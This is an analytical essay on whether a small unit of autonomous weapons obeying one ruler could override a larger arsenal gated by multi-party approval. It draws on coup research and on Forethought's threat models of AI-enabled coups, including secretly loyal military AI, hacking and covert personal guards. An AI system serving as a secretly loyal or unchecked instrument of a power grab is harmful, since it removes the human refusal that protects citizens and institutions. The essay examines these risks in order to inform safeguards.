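# How small an unchecked automated force could override an arsenal that needs authorization

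## Why a ruler might not need to replace the whole arsenal

An autonomous weapon can find and attack a target without a person steering it at that moment. A state that owns many of them has to decide whose order sets them going, and one option is to require several people to agree first. Suppose a state has chosen that option. It owns 9,000 armed drones and ground robots, which stay inactive until five of seven people approve their use: the president, the defence minister, the chief of the general staff, two senior judges and two leaders of the legislature. The president then orders another 1,000 machines of the same types as a guard force, and the contract leaves the approval requirement out. The new machines obey the president alone. (All of these numbers are invented.)

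No one has broken or repealed the approval requirement, and it still covers 9,000 of the 10,000 machines. Its power to restrain the president now depends on what the other 1,000 can do while the rest are unauthorized. Anyone who designs such a requirement needs to know this, because it protects much less than it seems to if a president can get around it with a modest purchase.

The 9,000 machines are a gated force, meaning weapons that act only after a set number of authorized people approve. The seven people who can approve are keyholders, and the release threshold is five approvals. The 1,000 new machines are an unchecked unit, an armed force, here mostly automated, that obeys one person or a small group without anyone else's approval. If the president used them to shut the legislature or defy the courts, that would be a self-coup, an illegal seizure of wider powers by someone who already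 heads the government. No state has publicly put an arsenal of this kind into service, so the forces described here are hypothetical.

Self-coups matter more here than coups by generals. Tom Davidson, who studies the political risks of advanced AI at the research institute Forethought, argued on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP in August 2025 that mature democracies have held up well against military coups but less well against leaders who remove the checks on their own office. Davidson's fullest example was Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Unlike a plotting colonel, a head of government also has the authority to buy weapons and a respectable reason for wanting them to obey.

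### Soldiers as a check on rulers

Rulers have always needed other people to do their fighting and policing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this need restrains a government. If a government mistreats its soldiers and police, or the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand by while someone else does. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

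A ruler depends on more than the army. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude AI models should behave, says that power grabs have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. It treats that need as a natural check, because the attempt fails when enough people refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings.

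Soldiers' refusal to follow orders is an uneven check on rulers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and soldiers who refuse one ruler's orders may carry out another's. Refusal seems most dependable where soldiers expect their colleagues to refuse too. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that US military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law, see their loyalty as owed to the Constitution, and assume their colleagues feel the same.

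A machine has no scruples unless someone builds them in. Davidson thought it might be legal under current US law to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief's instructions, although this would go against the evident purpose of the Constitution. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises the related worry that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

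An approval requirement increases the number of people who must agree before automated weapons can be used. Amodei suggests more direct oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. Forethought lists multi-party authorization for autonomous weapons among the policy ideas it would like more people to think through, along with a limit on how much autonomous force any one person can command. The main alternative is to design the machines to refuse some orders themselves. Anthropic asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have required, and to refuse as a soldier might. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would also want autonomous military systems to refuse some orders even when a commander insists the orders are legal, but they expect people to hesitate before trusting machines with such judgements, which an approval requirement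 leaves to humans.

The seven keyholders are a weak substitute, though, for the many soldiers who could refuse orders in a human army. The number of people who can refuse grows with the size of a human army's operation, but in the gated force it stays at seven whether the order concerns ten machines or all 9,000. Keyholders also do more to restore the power to refuse than the power to turn on the government. In this example, any three of the seven can stop a release by withholding approval. To use the force against the president, who is one of the seven, five of the other six would have to agree, and one of those six is the president's own defence minister.

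The requirement also covers only the weapons to which someone has attached it. Forethought notes that in the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. A rule like this applies to new weapons purchases only as long as the ruler's own officials choose to keep it.

### The argument from a few battalions

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about militaries that have widely deployed fully autonomous systems. But they argue in the Forethought report that the danger begins before a military has automated everything, because coups have succeeded with “just a few battalions” where the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, and the three African coups cited in the report's footnote took even fewer, with 150 in the largest.

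Anyone planning a coup has had to recruit willing soldiers and then keep the rest from intervening. In mature democracies, plans fail at recruitment because hardly anyone in uniform would join. Machines that obey one person remove that obstacle. Successful coups have often involved a small number of soldiers, so a small number of machines could be enough, provided each can do roughly what a soldier would have done.

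Owning 1,000 obedient machines would not by itself keep the rest of the army from intervening. The historical claim holds only for cases in which the rest of the army stood aside, and it is drawn from coups that succeeded. These examples show that a small force can be enough, but showing that it usually is would require knowing how often forces of the same size tried and failed.

The Forethought report describes four routes to a coup with military AI. Three of them use systems that the armed forces already have, through a command structure that puts one person's orders first, loyalties that a developer has hidden in the software, or hacking. The other is to build a new force quickly and in secret. A head of state, for example, might do this by abusing procurement procedures to build a “personal guard”. The president's order for 1,000 machines is closest to this example.

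The three authors concede that such a build-up is hard today. It takes many people a long time, so others would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge a national military. They expect this to change once AI can do both the design and the manufacturing without human workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* goes further and raises the possibility that even a non-state actor could build an automated military from scratch. On AXRP, Davidson was more cautious about a force built wholly outside the official military, because that scenario depends heavily on what superintelligent AI could achieve with fairly little physical infrastructure. A guard force that a president orders openly, through the ordinary budget, requires fewer assumptions about technology, but it also requires the political assumption that legislators, officials and officers would see the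 force coming and let it happen.

In the same interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that a coup would be harder to start if an army's AI systems varied in their loyalties as much as people do. Davidson answered that roughly 10% of the systems would be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

This was an illustration from a conversation about hidden loyalties inside one automated army, and no data supported it. It still applies to the president's 1,000 machines, which are also a tenth of the total, and it may fit the gated case even better. Davidson had to assume that the 90% would be passive, whereas a gated force is designed to stay passive until enough keyholders approve. A safeguard against misuse could therefore keep the rest of the arsenal from stopping a small unit. The Forethought report similarly suggests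 in a footnote that a head of state who cannot take control of the military's AI systems might still be able to stop them from opposing a coup.

On Davidson's account, a minority of the military can succeed while members of the majority are unsure what the others think and find it dangerous to ask. Most people would expect the larger side to win. Filan had said earlier in the conversation that two thirds of a military ought to beat one third, except perhaps where the smaller side holds the best weapons. Davidson agreed, for the case in which the two thirds all know that they are on the same side.

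Both expect the larger force to win if it fights together, but they disagree about how likely it is to fight at all. Automation could raise or lower that likelihood. Mutual distrust can't divide the 9,000 gated machines, and seven keyholders can confer much more easily than thousands of officers. But a ruler also has far fewer people to frighten, mislead or win over.

### Enough for which task

The Forethought report recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Turning this into a rule requires a numerical limit, which the report doesn't give. A single limit would be hard to defend because an unchecked unit might have to do three things for its ruler, and each needs a force of a different size.

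Taking the seat of government means controlling the offices from which a state issues its orders. The size of the force required depends on how many of these offices there are and who guards them, and hardly at all on the country's population. The coups with 150 soldiers or fewer are evidence about this task. A president who attempts a self-coup already holds office and needs only to shut out the legislature and the courts.

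The number of machines needed to keep other armed forces out depends on how many of those forces intervene. They include the regular army, the police and the machines that need authorization. If they all stay where they are, the unit needs almost no machines for this task. If they move together, the unit has to hold its own in combat. By Filan's arithmetic, its 1,000 machines would then face 9,000, plus any human soldiers the state still employs.

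Controlling the population takes longest, and the force required grows with the number of people who resist. Davidson mentioned a military coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the country returned to a more democratic government. The soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else and could not run it well without its cooperation. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI might loosen that constraint by doing the work of people who refuse to cooperate.

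For this reason, imagined scenarios differ enormously in scale. In one from the Forethought report, thousands of small drones patrol a capital after a coup. Amodei pictures a swarm of millions or billions that could suppress dissent by following every citizen around. Neither figure is an estimate, but the gap is about what one would expect between guarding one city in the first days and watching a whole country indefinitely. Davidson's sketch of a self-coup is closer to the smaller scenario. In it, the president uses the machines mainly to send protesters home and shows no more force than necessary, because it helps to look legitimate. A unit with that job has to deal with the people who come out into the street, who are far fewer than the whole population.

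The three tasks also draw on the same machines. Those guarding the capital cannot also watch a provincial garrison or patrol a second city, so a unit large enough for any one task may be too small for all three at once. The number needed to keep other forces out is the most uncertain. It ranges from close to zero to the strength of an entire army, and the outcome depends largely on officers outside the unit.

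## Why a larger army often stands aside

When a small force tries to seize power, every officer outside it has to decide whether to fight it, join it or wait. In the 2014 book *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, studied how officers make that choice. Singh spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and analysed every coup attempt worldwide from 1950 to 2000, as he explained on the political science site Good Authority.

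### Battles, elections and coordination

Singh argued against two established views of coups. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side should win. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, associates this view with the strategist Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on coups compares the strength and competence of rebels and loyalists. If coups are battles, a president with 1,000 machines should lose to an opponent with 9,000 similar ones. The other view treats a coup as a violent election, in which each side tries to persuade undecided officers and politicians that it is in the right. An unpopular president should then lose however many machines each side has.

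Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Officers don't want to be on the losing side, so one who prefers the existing government may still tolerate its overthrow if most colleagues seem likely to do so. In *Why Turkey’s coup failed, according to an expert* (2016), Singh describes a small group of plotters, perhaps a small group of committed loyalists, and a large majority in between who choose the side they think will win, which does win once enough of them have chosen it.

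Officers also have better motives than self-preservation. In *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), a Democracy Paradox podcast interview, Singh says that officers are very afraid of dragging their country into a civil war, and that some backed the side that was starting to win although they would have preferred the other. Officers also told Singh they would not sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz writes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that this helps explain why most coups involve few casualties.

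The failed Soviet coup of 1991 is difficult to explain as a battle. Its leaders had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but they called off the attack on parliament after becoming almost certain that their troops would not obey. Officers also don't seem to choose sides the way voters do. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. Singh also found that coups were no less likely to succeed against governments one would expect to be popular, such as democracies and those with fast-growing economies, though this evidence is indirect because most countries had no continuous opinion polling.

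### One officer's decision

A small calculation shows how an army can fail to act even when most of its officers would like to. Suppose an officer gains 1 from resisting a coup successfully, loses 4 from resisting in vain, and gets 0 by waiting. (These numbers are invented. The loss is larger than the gain because failed resistance can mean prison or death.) If p is the probability that resistance succeeds, resisting is worth p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 on average. This is more than 0 only if p is above 80%. In general, an officer who gains a from success and loses b from failure resists only if

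p > b / (a + b).

An officer who is 75% sure that resistance would succeed therefore waits. If every officer is 75% sure, they all wait, and a coup they all thought they could probably defeat succeeds.

The value of p depends mostly on what other officers do. Suppose there are ten garrison commanders who all stand to gain and lose the same amounts, and resistance succeeds if at least six of them resist. They all resist if each is confident that the others will, and none of them do if each is confident that the others will wait. The commanders have the same troops and political opinions in both cases.

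Fairly small changes in expectations can determine whether the commanders resist. Suppose a commander thinks each of the other nine has a 60% chance of resisting, independently of the others. The chance that at least five resist is then 73%, so the commander waits. If the estimate for each colleague rises to 65%, the chance of success rises to 83%, and the commander resists. A rumour or a televised statement could easily shift an estimate by that much.

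Waiting may also be risky, since whoever wins may punish those who held back. If waiting carries a penalty of 1 regardless of who wins, the officer needs to be only 60% sure before resisting. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, models coups in which the losers are purged, and finds that undecided people take sides early instead of leaving the risk to others. They can join either side, however, so fear of a purge doesn't necessarily help the government. In the model, a reputation for savagery helps the plotters up to a point, beyond which people no longer find them worth joining.

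### Rank and success

Singh's dataset covers 471 coup attempts, of which 238 succeeded. Hale (2018), in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, reports Singh's success rates by the rank of the leaders: almost 70% for coups from the top of the military (usually generals), just over 40% for those from the middle (majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels), and under 30% for those from the bottom (captains down to enlisted soldiers).

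Coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by majors and colonels, even though majors and colonels run the fighting units. Singh argues that generals can more easily convince the rest of the army that the matter is settled. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, objects that generals can also give orders to more troops. He adds that the statistical case for the theory rests on only two patterns, the leaders' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups.

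A later dataset, from Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz's *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (2021), instead sorts 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by the leaders' political position. Attempts by officers who belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and members of a ruling junta, succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for attempts by other officers, mostly from the lower and middle ranks. Egypt's Colonel Nasser counts as an outsider in the 1952 coup but as an insider in the 1954 coup, because he already sat on the junta by then.

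The gap between insiders and outsiders fits Singh's theory, and Albrecht and colleagues likewise attribute it to senior insiders being better at coordinating. But it doesn't fully answer Sutton, because a service chief has more soldiers than a captain as well as better connections, and the success rates can't separate the effects of the two advantages.

In the six datasets that Albrecht and colleagues compare, between about 40% and just over 50% of coup attempts succeeded. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, whose dataset many later studies use, counted 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive, and count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

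Plotters choose when to move, and they tend to move when their chances look good enough, so the 49.7% success rate is not the odds facing any new plot. Capozza argues that the rate therefore measures how much risk plotters will accept and gives no information about the governments they attack. Powell and Thyne also exclude plots and rumours, because these are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them. Their count therefore omits any plot that collapsed because no soldier would join it, a kind of failure that obedient machines would make rarer.

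None of these success rates is broken down by the number of troops who took part, which is the largest gap in the evidence on how small a force can be. According to Albrecht and colleagues, earlier datasets recorded little beyond whether a coup attempt occurred and whether it succeeded. Nobody can therefore use these figures to find a size below which coups usually fail, or to check whether a few hundred soldiers succeed as often as a few thousand.

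The figures also describe a different kind of event from a president seizing power with a private force. Powell and Thyne removed 52 cases in which the chief executive seized power, and Albrecht and colleagues count only attempts to replace an incumbent. Singh's Ghanaian case studies include one self-coup, from 1975, but Rabinowitz objects in The Strategy Bridge that it was an ordinary purge by an autocrat and offers the theory little support.

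### Where officers' expectations come from

Singh's critics mostly accept that expectations matter but doubt that plotters can shape them as freely as the theory implies. Orbach, a historian of coups in Germany and Japan, notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that the dataset leaves out everything before 1950. In the German plot of July 1944, the conspirators kept assuring colleagues that the whole army was with them, but this wasn't credible while Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in 1936, some undecided officers were starting to lean towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt.

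Orbach concludes, contrary to Singh, that ideology and civilians can decide a coup. The two positions are closer than they look, because ideology also shapes what officers expect others to do. A German officer who privately despised Hitler still had to reckon with soldiers who worshipped him. But some people also act on loyalty without calculating who will win. Singh presented a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana as one that nearly succeeded through control of information, but Rabinowitz mentions that it failed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

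Expectations can also protect a government. During Spain's attempted coup of 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform and opposed it. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup. A self-coup is harder to defeat in this way because the person with the most authority to speak for the state is carrying it out. Officers have less reason to expect their colleagues to resist the president than to resist a rebellious colonel.

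### Machines and keyholders

Singh studied human forces, so applying the findings to automated ones is an inference. A broadcast can't demoralize the 9,000 machines that need authorization or make them change sides, but the people who authorize them are as open to such pressure as any officer.

Releasing the gated force against the president's machines requires five of the six other keyholders to approve. Suppose a keyholder faces the same gains and losses as the officer above, and the gated force is sure to win once released. The keyholder should then approve only if the chance that at least four of the remaining five will also approve is above 80%. If each of those five has an independent 80% chance of approving, the chance that at least four do is only 74%, so the keyholder holds back.

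For an 80% chance of release, each of the five keyholders besides the president would have to be about 83% likely to approve. The ten garrison commanders needed to think each colleague only about 63% likely to resist, because their resistance could succeed with four people staying out, while the release fails if two of the five withhold approval. A demanding release threshold makes misuse harder but also makes a joint defence harder to start. The keyholders could ease this problem by talking to one another, so that their decisions are not independent guesses. Keeping the president from finding out who approved could also help, because keyholders would then risk less if the vote failed.

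Automation also affects the willingness to fight, in two opposing ways. Human officers hesitate partly because they would be killing fellow soldiers and risking their own. Destroying a robot kills no fellow soldier, so officers and keyholders may be more willing to attack an automated unit. But an automated unit would not give up when its cause looked lost. Singh observed that supporters of the 2016 Turkish coup attempt surrendered even though they might face trial for treason. If everyone knows that a ruler's machines will keep fighting until someone destroys or disables them, resistance looks harder and more dangerous from the start.

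It is hard to know which effect would be larger, but both would make a coup more like a battle. Sutton notes that Singh's model assumes that an army's factions care more about avoiding bloodshed among themselves than about getting their way. That assumption weakens as fights between machines cost less blood, and the outcome then depends more on numbers and quality. A ruler with a small unit therefore can't count on a larger automated force standing aside for the reasons human armies have, and would have to rely on keyholders failing to agree.

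### When nobody needs to join

The main objection is that armies in established democracies don't behave like the armies in most coup datasets, because their soldiers expect one another to refuse, as Davidson said of the US military. Singh's theory explains why this expectation is powerful. In the Democracy Paradox interview, he says that a norm binds people because each expects the others to act on it. He also says that coups succeed rarely, if at all, in consolidated democracies, and that in January 2021 the US military wanted no part in keeping a president in office after he had lost an election.

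It is less certain how far this protection extends. Singh's earlier statistical work found that democracies in general were no less likely than other governments to face coup attempts. Good Authority's *Turkey’s coup attempt was unusual, but not for the reasons you might* (2016) counts more than a dozen democracies, established and transitional, where coups replaced the leader after 2000. The countries that seem safe are long-standing democracies, most of them wealthy, and Singh says no one knows exactly why. They may have more legitimacy, or their institutions may be better at catching plots early.

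A professional army may also fail to resist a self-coup, because it is used to obeying the president. Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, argues that weaker and apolitical armies are more likely to help a president carry out a coup, while politicised armies are more likely to stage their own. Tunisia's army obeyed when President Kais Saied ordered it to shut down parliament in 2021. One Tunisian general told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional would itself have been an intervention in politics.

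Grewal lists Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022 as cases in which presidents failed because the military would not back them. The officers' refusal was enough in each case because the president had no other force that could act in the military's place.

An unchecked automated unit makes officers' refusal to join a self-coup much less effective. If 1,000 machines can close the parliament building, the president no longer needs soldiers to do it. The soldiers only have to stay in barracks, which officers who refuse to take part do anyway. To stop the self-coup, officers would have to act against a force commanded by their own head of state. Their shared norm against taking part may not support that, especially if they have learned that good soldiers stay out of politics.

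In the earlier calculation, officers could be 95% sure that their colleagues disapprove of the president and still think those colleagues unlikely to fight. Disapproval used to be enough to prevent a coup because it left the plotters without recruits. An automated force doesn't need those recruits, so it weakens the democratic safeguard where it was strongest. Officers might still resist together, but this has rarely been tested in established democracies.

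Officers would be more likely to resist together if they had a shared signal that the president had broken the law. Grewal recommends letting armies and parliaments refer doubtful orders to a court, so that officers needn't judge legality alone. Singh's theory suggests that the court should also announce its answer publicly. He told On the Media that broadcasts matter in a coup because they create common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears the message and knows that everyone else has heard it. A private legal opinion could convince each commander that an order was unlawful, but none would know whether the others had seen the opinion.

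## What small units achieved and where they failed

The coup datasets don't include troop numbers, so the evidence about small forces has to come from individual cases. Of the nine below, four succeeded and four failed. In the ninth, the Russian mercenary company Wagner marched towards Moscow in June 2023 and stopped even though it had met little resistance.

| Case | Took part | Total armed forces | Share | Did other forces fight? | Outcome |
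|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, May 1961 | About 3,500 | About 600,000 | 0.6% | Barely | Success |
| Liberia, April 1980 | 17 at the start | 5,000–6,000 | 0.3% | Barely | Success |
| Ghana, December 1981 | No firm count; probably under 150 at the start | About 10,000 | About 1% or less | Some units did | Success |
| Niger, July 2023 | 700–2,000 | 25,000–33,000 | 2–8% | No | Success |
| Algiers, April 1961 | About 1,000 on the first night, up to 25,000 later | 400,000–450,000 in Algeria | 0.2–6% | Barely; many refused to follow | Collapsed within days |
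| Turkey, July 2016 | 8,651 | About 575,000 | 1.5% | Yes, with the police | Failed overnight |
| Wagner, June 2023 | 5,000–8,000 by most estimates; 25,000 by its leader's | About 1.15 million | 0.4–2% | A few, mostly from the air | Stopped short of Moscow |
| South Korea, December 2024 | About 1,600 soldiers, plus 3,100 police | About 500,000 | 0.3% (soldiers only) | No | Failed within hours |
| Niger, August 2026 | Hundreds | About 33,000 or more | Roughly 1–3% | Yes, with foreign help | Failed within a day |

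All these numbers are approximate, and some come from people with a reason to distort them. Turkey's general staff published its count after the coup failed, when it suited the army to describe the plotters as a tiny minority. South Korean prosecutors supplied the figures for 2024. The total for Algiers leaves out French troops stationed elsewhere. The number for Niger in 2026 is the vaguest. State media spoke of "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). Hamid Ngadé, an opponent of the regime interviewed in Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026), estimated that the whole battalion that led the mutiny had about 1,000 soldiers.

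The successful forces made up between 0.3% and 8% of the military and the failed ones between 0.2% and 6%, so their shares hardly differed. Seventeen men succeeded in Liberia, while more than 8,000 with tanks and aircraft failed in Turkey. The 1,000 machines in the invented example would be 10% of the automated force, a larger share than any in the table. But a machine isn't equivalent to a soldier, and the state would also have human soldiers.

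### South Korea, 1961

In the early hours of 16 May 1961, Major General Park Chung-hee moved about 3,500 soldiers into Seoul, mostly marines, paratroopers and artillerymen. They exchanged fire briefly with military police at a bridge over the Han River and met almost no other resistance.

The army chief of staff, Chang Do-yong, had heard about the plot beforehand. He sent military police to the bridge that night but never ordered a serious attack. At dawn the plotters announced on the radio that a revolutionary committee had taken over, and they named Chang as its chairman without his consent. Officers in other garrisons couldn't tell that he hadn't agreed. Chang wavered, then took the post.

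Park's side was also unreliable. Someone reported the plot the evening before, and troops from one division that should have taken part stayed behind. Park went ahead with fewer soldiers than planned.

The First Army, which guarded the front with North Korea, was much larger than Park's force and could have stopped him. The American general Carter Magruder had operational control over it as head of the United Nations Command. He publicly told South Korean troops to support the elected government and wanted President Yun Posun to agree to use force against Park. Yun refused because he feared a civil war that North Korea could exploit. The prime minister, Chang Myon, hid in a convent for more than two days and gave the army no orders. Magruder would not send the troops unless the government asked him to. On 18 May Chang resigned, and the plotters arrested the First Army's commander, who had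 opposed them but had waited to act.

The First Army resembled a gated force because the general who controlled it believed he needed civilian approval to use it. Of the two civilians who could have approved, one refused and the other had disappeared. Park therefore needed only a few people to hesitate for about two days, and didn't have to defeat the larger force or win most of it over.

### Turkey, 2016

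The Turkish plotters had more than twice as many people as Park, along with dozens of aircraft and more than 70 tanks. They planned to begin at 3 a.m. on 16 July 2016, but an officer told the intelligence service about the plan the previous afternoon, and they moved the start to that evening, when much of the country was still awake and could follow events on television.

Most units stayed in their barracks, and they learned early on that the high command was not behind the coup. The plotters seized the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, who by his own account refused to endorse them. The prime minister announced that a group was acting outside the chain of command, and the general in charge of the First Army in Istanbul publicly condemned the coup. Shortly after midnight, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on a private television channel by video call and asked people to go out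 into the streets. Police and some soldiers fought the plotters. The official death toll, which excludes the plotters, is about 250.

About a third of the 8,651 participants were conscripts or cadets. Many said afterwards that their officers had told them they were going on an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack. Soldiers who had occupied a bridge over the Bosphorus surrendered in the morning, surrounded by police and civilians.

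The coup failed even though it had soldiers who were willing to shoot. Some fired on crowds during the night, and pilots bombed the parliament building, but the plotters still failed to persuade other commanders that they were winning.

### South Korea, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol was already in office when he declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A decree that night banned political activity, including the work of the National Assembly. The constitution let the Assembly end martial law by majority vote, so Yoon had to prevent a vote. He had about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police for the whole operation, but only a few hundred of the soldiers went to the Assembly.

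Few of the people involved knew why they were there. Officers responsible for the capital's airspace held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain the flight's purpose. Police blocked the gates, but lawmakers climbed over the fence while civilians and staff obstructed the soldiers. The defence minister had warned commanders that he would punish disobedience. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, which he did not do. Yoon denied giving that order, but the Constitutional Court accepted that he had. Another officer told reinforcements to wait before crossing the bridge that leads to the Assembly.

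About two and a half hours after Yoon declared martial law, all 190 lawmakers present voted to end it. The soldiers withdrew, and he lifted martial law before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

The rest of the armed forces, almost half a million people, stayed where they were and did not try to stop Yoon. The outcome depended on a few hundred soldiers and their commanders.

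### Niger, 2023 and 2026

Niger's presidential guard seized power in 2023 and had to defend it three years later, so what one small unit could do can be compared in both roles. Estimates of its size differ. VOA's *Analysts*, a Reuters reconstruction based on 15 interviews, gives about 700 at the time of the coup, after President Mohamed Bazoum had cut its numbers. Africa Confidential's *A coup foretold but not averted* (2023) gives 2,000. Bazoum lived inside the guard's compound in the capital, Niamey. ADF Magazine's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) quotes the researcher Abdourahmane Idrissa as saying that no other security force had direct contact with the president.

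The guard's commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, had saved Bazoum from a coup attempt in 2021 but now expected to lose his post. On 26 July 2023, Tiani's soldiers confined the president to his residence. Around noon, the presidency announced that the army and the National Guard, a separate force, were ready to attack. National Guard troops took up positions around the compound later that day.

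Meanwhile the service chiefs met at a barracks. The presidential guard was the best-equipped force in the capital. Crisis Group's *The Attempted Coup in Niger* (2023) reports that the chiefs talked for hours before deciding against a fight that would divide the security forces and might kill the president and his family. That evening ten officers from the main branches announced on television that they had removed Bazoum. One was the second-in-command of the National Guard, whose troops were still besieging the compound. The next day the head of the armed forces said in a statement carried by Dawn that he was joining them "to avoid a deadly confrontation between the various forces", and the National Guard ended its siege.

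Two of the people Reuters interviewed said Tiani had sounded out a few commanders before the coup and waited until many of the capital's troops had left for celebrations a 20-hour drive away. He then sent Salifou Mody, a former armed forces chief whom Bazoum had removed, to win over the other branches, and stayed off television until they had declared their support.

The officers who joined the coup didn't necessarily want it. *Fact Sheet* (2023), from the conflict monitor ACLED, suggests that some may have been managing a crisis while taking the chance to remove a political system they disliked. Crisis Group notes that in Niger's coups of 1999 and 2010, too, one branch seized power and the others joined it, ostensibly to avoid fighting fellow soldiers. An officer who expected the same to happen again had little reason to attack the guard alone.

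On the night of 28 August 2026, the guard faced an uprising against Tiani's own government. Soldiers seized an air base at Niamey's airport and tried to capture the presidential palace and the state television station. Most of them belonged to special forces that had been fighting jihadists in the west of the country. They hoped other units would join them, but none did, according to RFI's *Niger* (2026).

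The mutineers had reason to expect sympathy, but other units that shared their anger didn't join the fight. In allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), the analyst Moussa Traoure describes Niger as having two armies in practice: the guard, which has had the best equipment and safest postings since 2023, and everyone else. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, mentions in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that soldiers at one garrison mutinied over poor supplies in 2025 and detained the senior officers who came to negotiate.

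The guard kept the mutineers out of the palace, a security source told AFP (Ehigiator, 2026, *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace*). It had more difficulty at the air base. Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, a think tank, said that the mutineers outnumbered the guard troops sent to retake the base, and that nobody could tell who was in control until Russia's Africa Corps intervened (Associated Press, 2026, *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta, how Russian forces intervened*).

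Some of the mutineers surrendered after long talks. That evening the guard attacked the rest with armoured vehicles, supported by Russian drones. The Africa Corps, a Russian paramilitary force, had only 200 to 300 people in Niger, but allAfrica's *Niger* (2026), a report by Radio France Internationale, calls the Russian role decisive. Algeria also sent four fighter jets at Niger's request, according to *Niger Retakes Military Base After Failed Coup Attempt* (2026).

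A small guard was therefore enough to capture a president and hold a palace, but it seems to have needed outside help against perhaps several hundred determined soldiers. The size needed for one task is a poor guide to the size needed for the other. In both years the army's reluctance to intervene also helped whoever already held the palace. Relying on the army to stop a self-coup is therefore risky, because the president already holds the palace when it begins.

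Nasr argued that the Russians were effective because a foreign force finds it easier to carry out all-out repression. Niger's officers had refused to attack the guard in 2023 partly to avoid killing other Nigerien soldiers, whereas the Russians were not firing on their own comrades. In that respect they resembled an automated unit more closely than any other force in these nine cases, and a few hundred of them may have decided the outcome. But they also had drones and fought beside the guard, so it is impossible to say how much of their success came from their willingness to fight.

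### What obedient machines would have changed

Of these cases, South Korea in 2024 is the one where a unit that obeyed every order would most likely have changed the result. Yoon had two and a half hours to get a few hundred soldiers to clear the parliamentary chamber, an order they found objectionable. Machines would not have waited at a bridge or asked about the purpose of a flight. Clearing the chamber would have removed the obstacle that stopped Yoon that night, but it wouldn't have guaranteed his success, since lawmakers could have tried to meet elsewhere and the courts, officials and the public might have rejected the result.

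Obedient machines would have solved only some of the Turkish plotters' problems. The machines wouldn't have informed on the plot or surrendered to a crowd in the morning. But Erdoğan could still have spoken on television, and senior commanders would still have opposed the coup. The plotters would also have needed the rest of the army to accept them, because 8,651 people couldn't run a country of almost 80 million, even if all of them followed orders.

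The Algiers putsch failed because too few other units joined it, not because the leading unit disobeyed. Four retired French generals wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, and on the night of 21 April 1961 about 1,000 paratroopers of the Foreign Legion took the city for them with hardly a shot fired. The generals were counting on the rest of the army in Algeria to follow. Some units did, but many commanders gave evasive answers and waited. On 23 April de Gaulle forbade soldiers to obey the rebels, and conscripts heard the broadcast on their transistor radios. Many then refused to cooperate with rebel officers, and the putsch collapsed within days. If machines had replaced the paratroopers, the generals would have been in much the same position, holding one city while the larger army refused to join.

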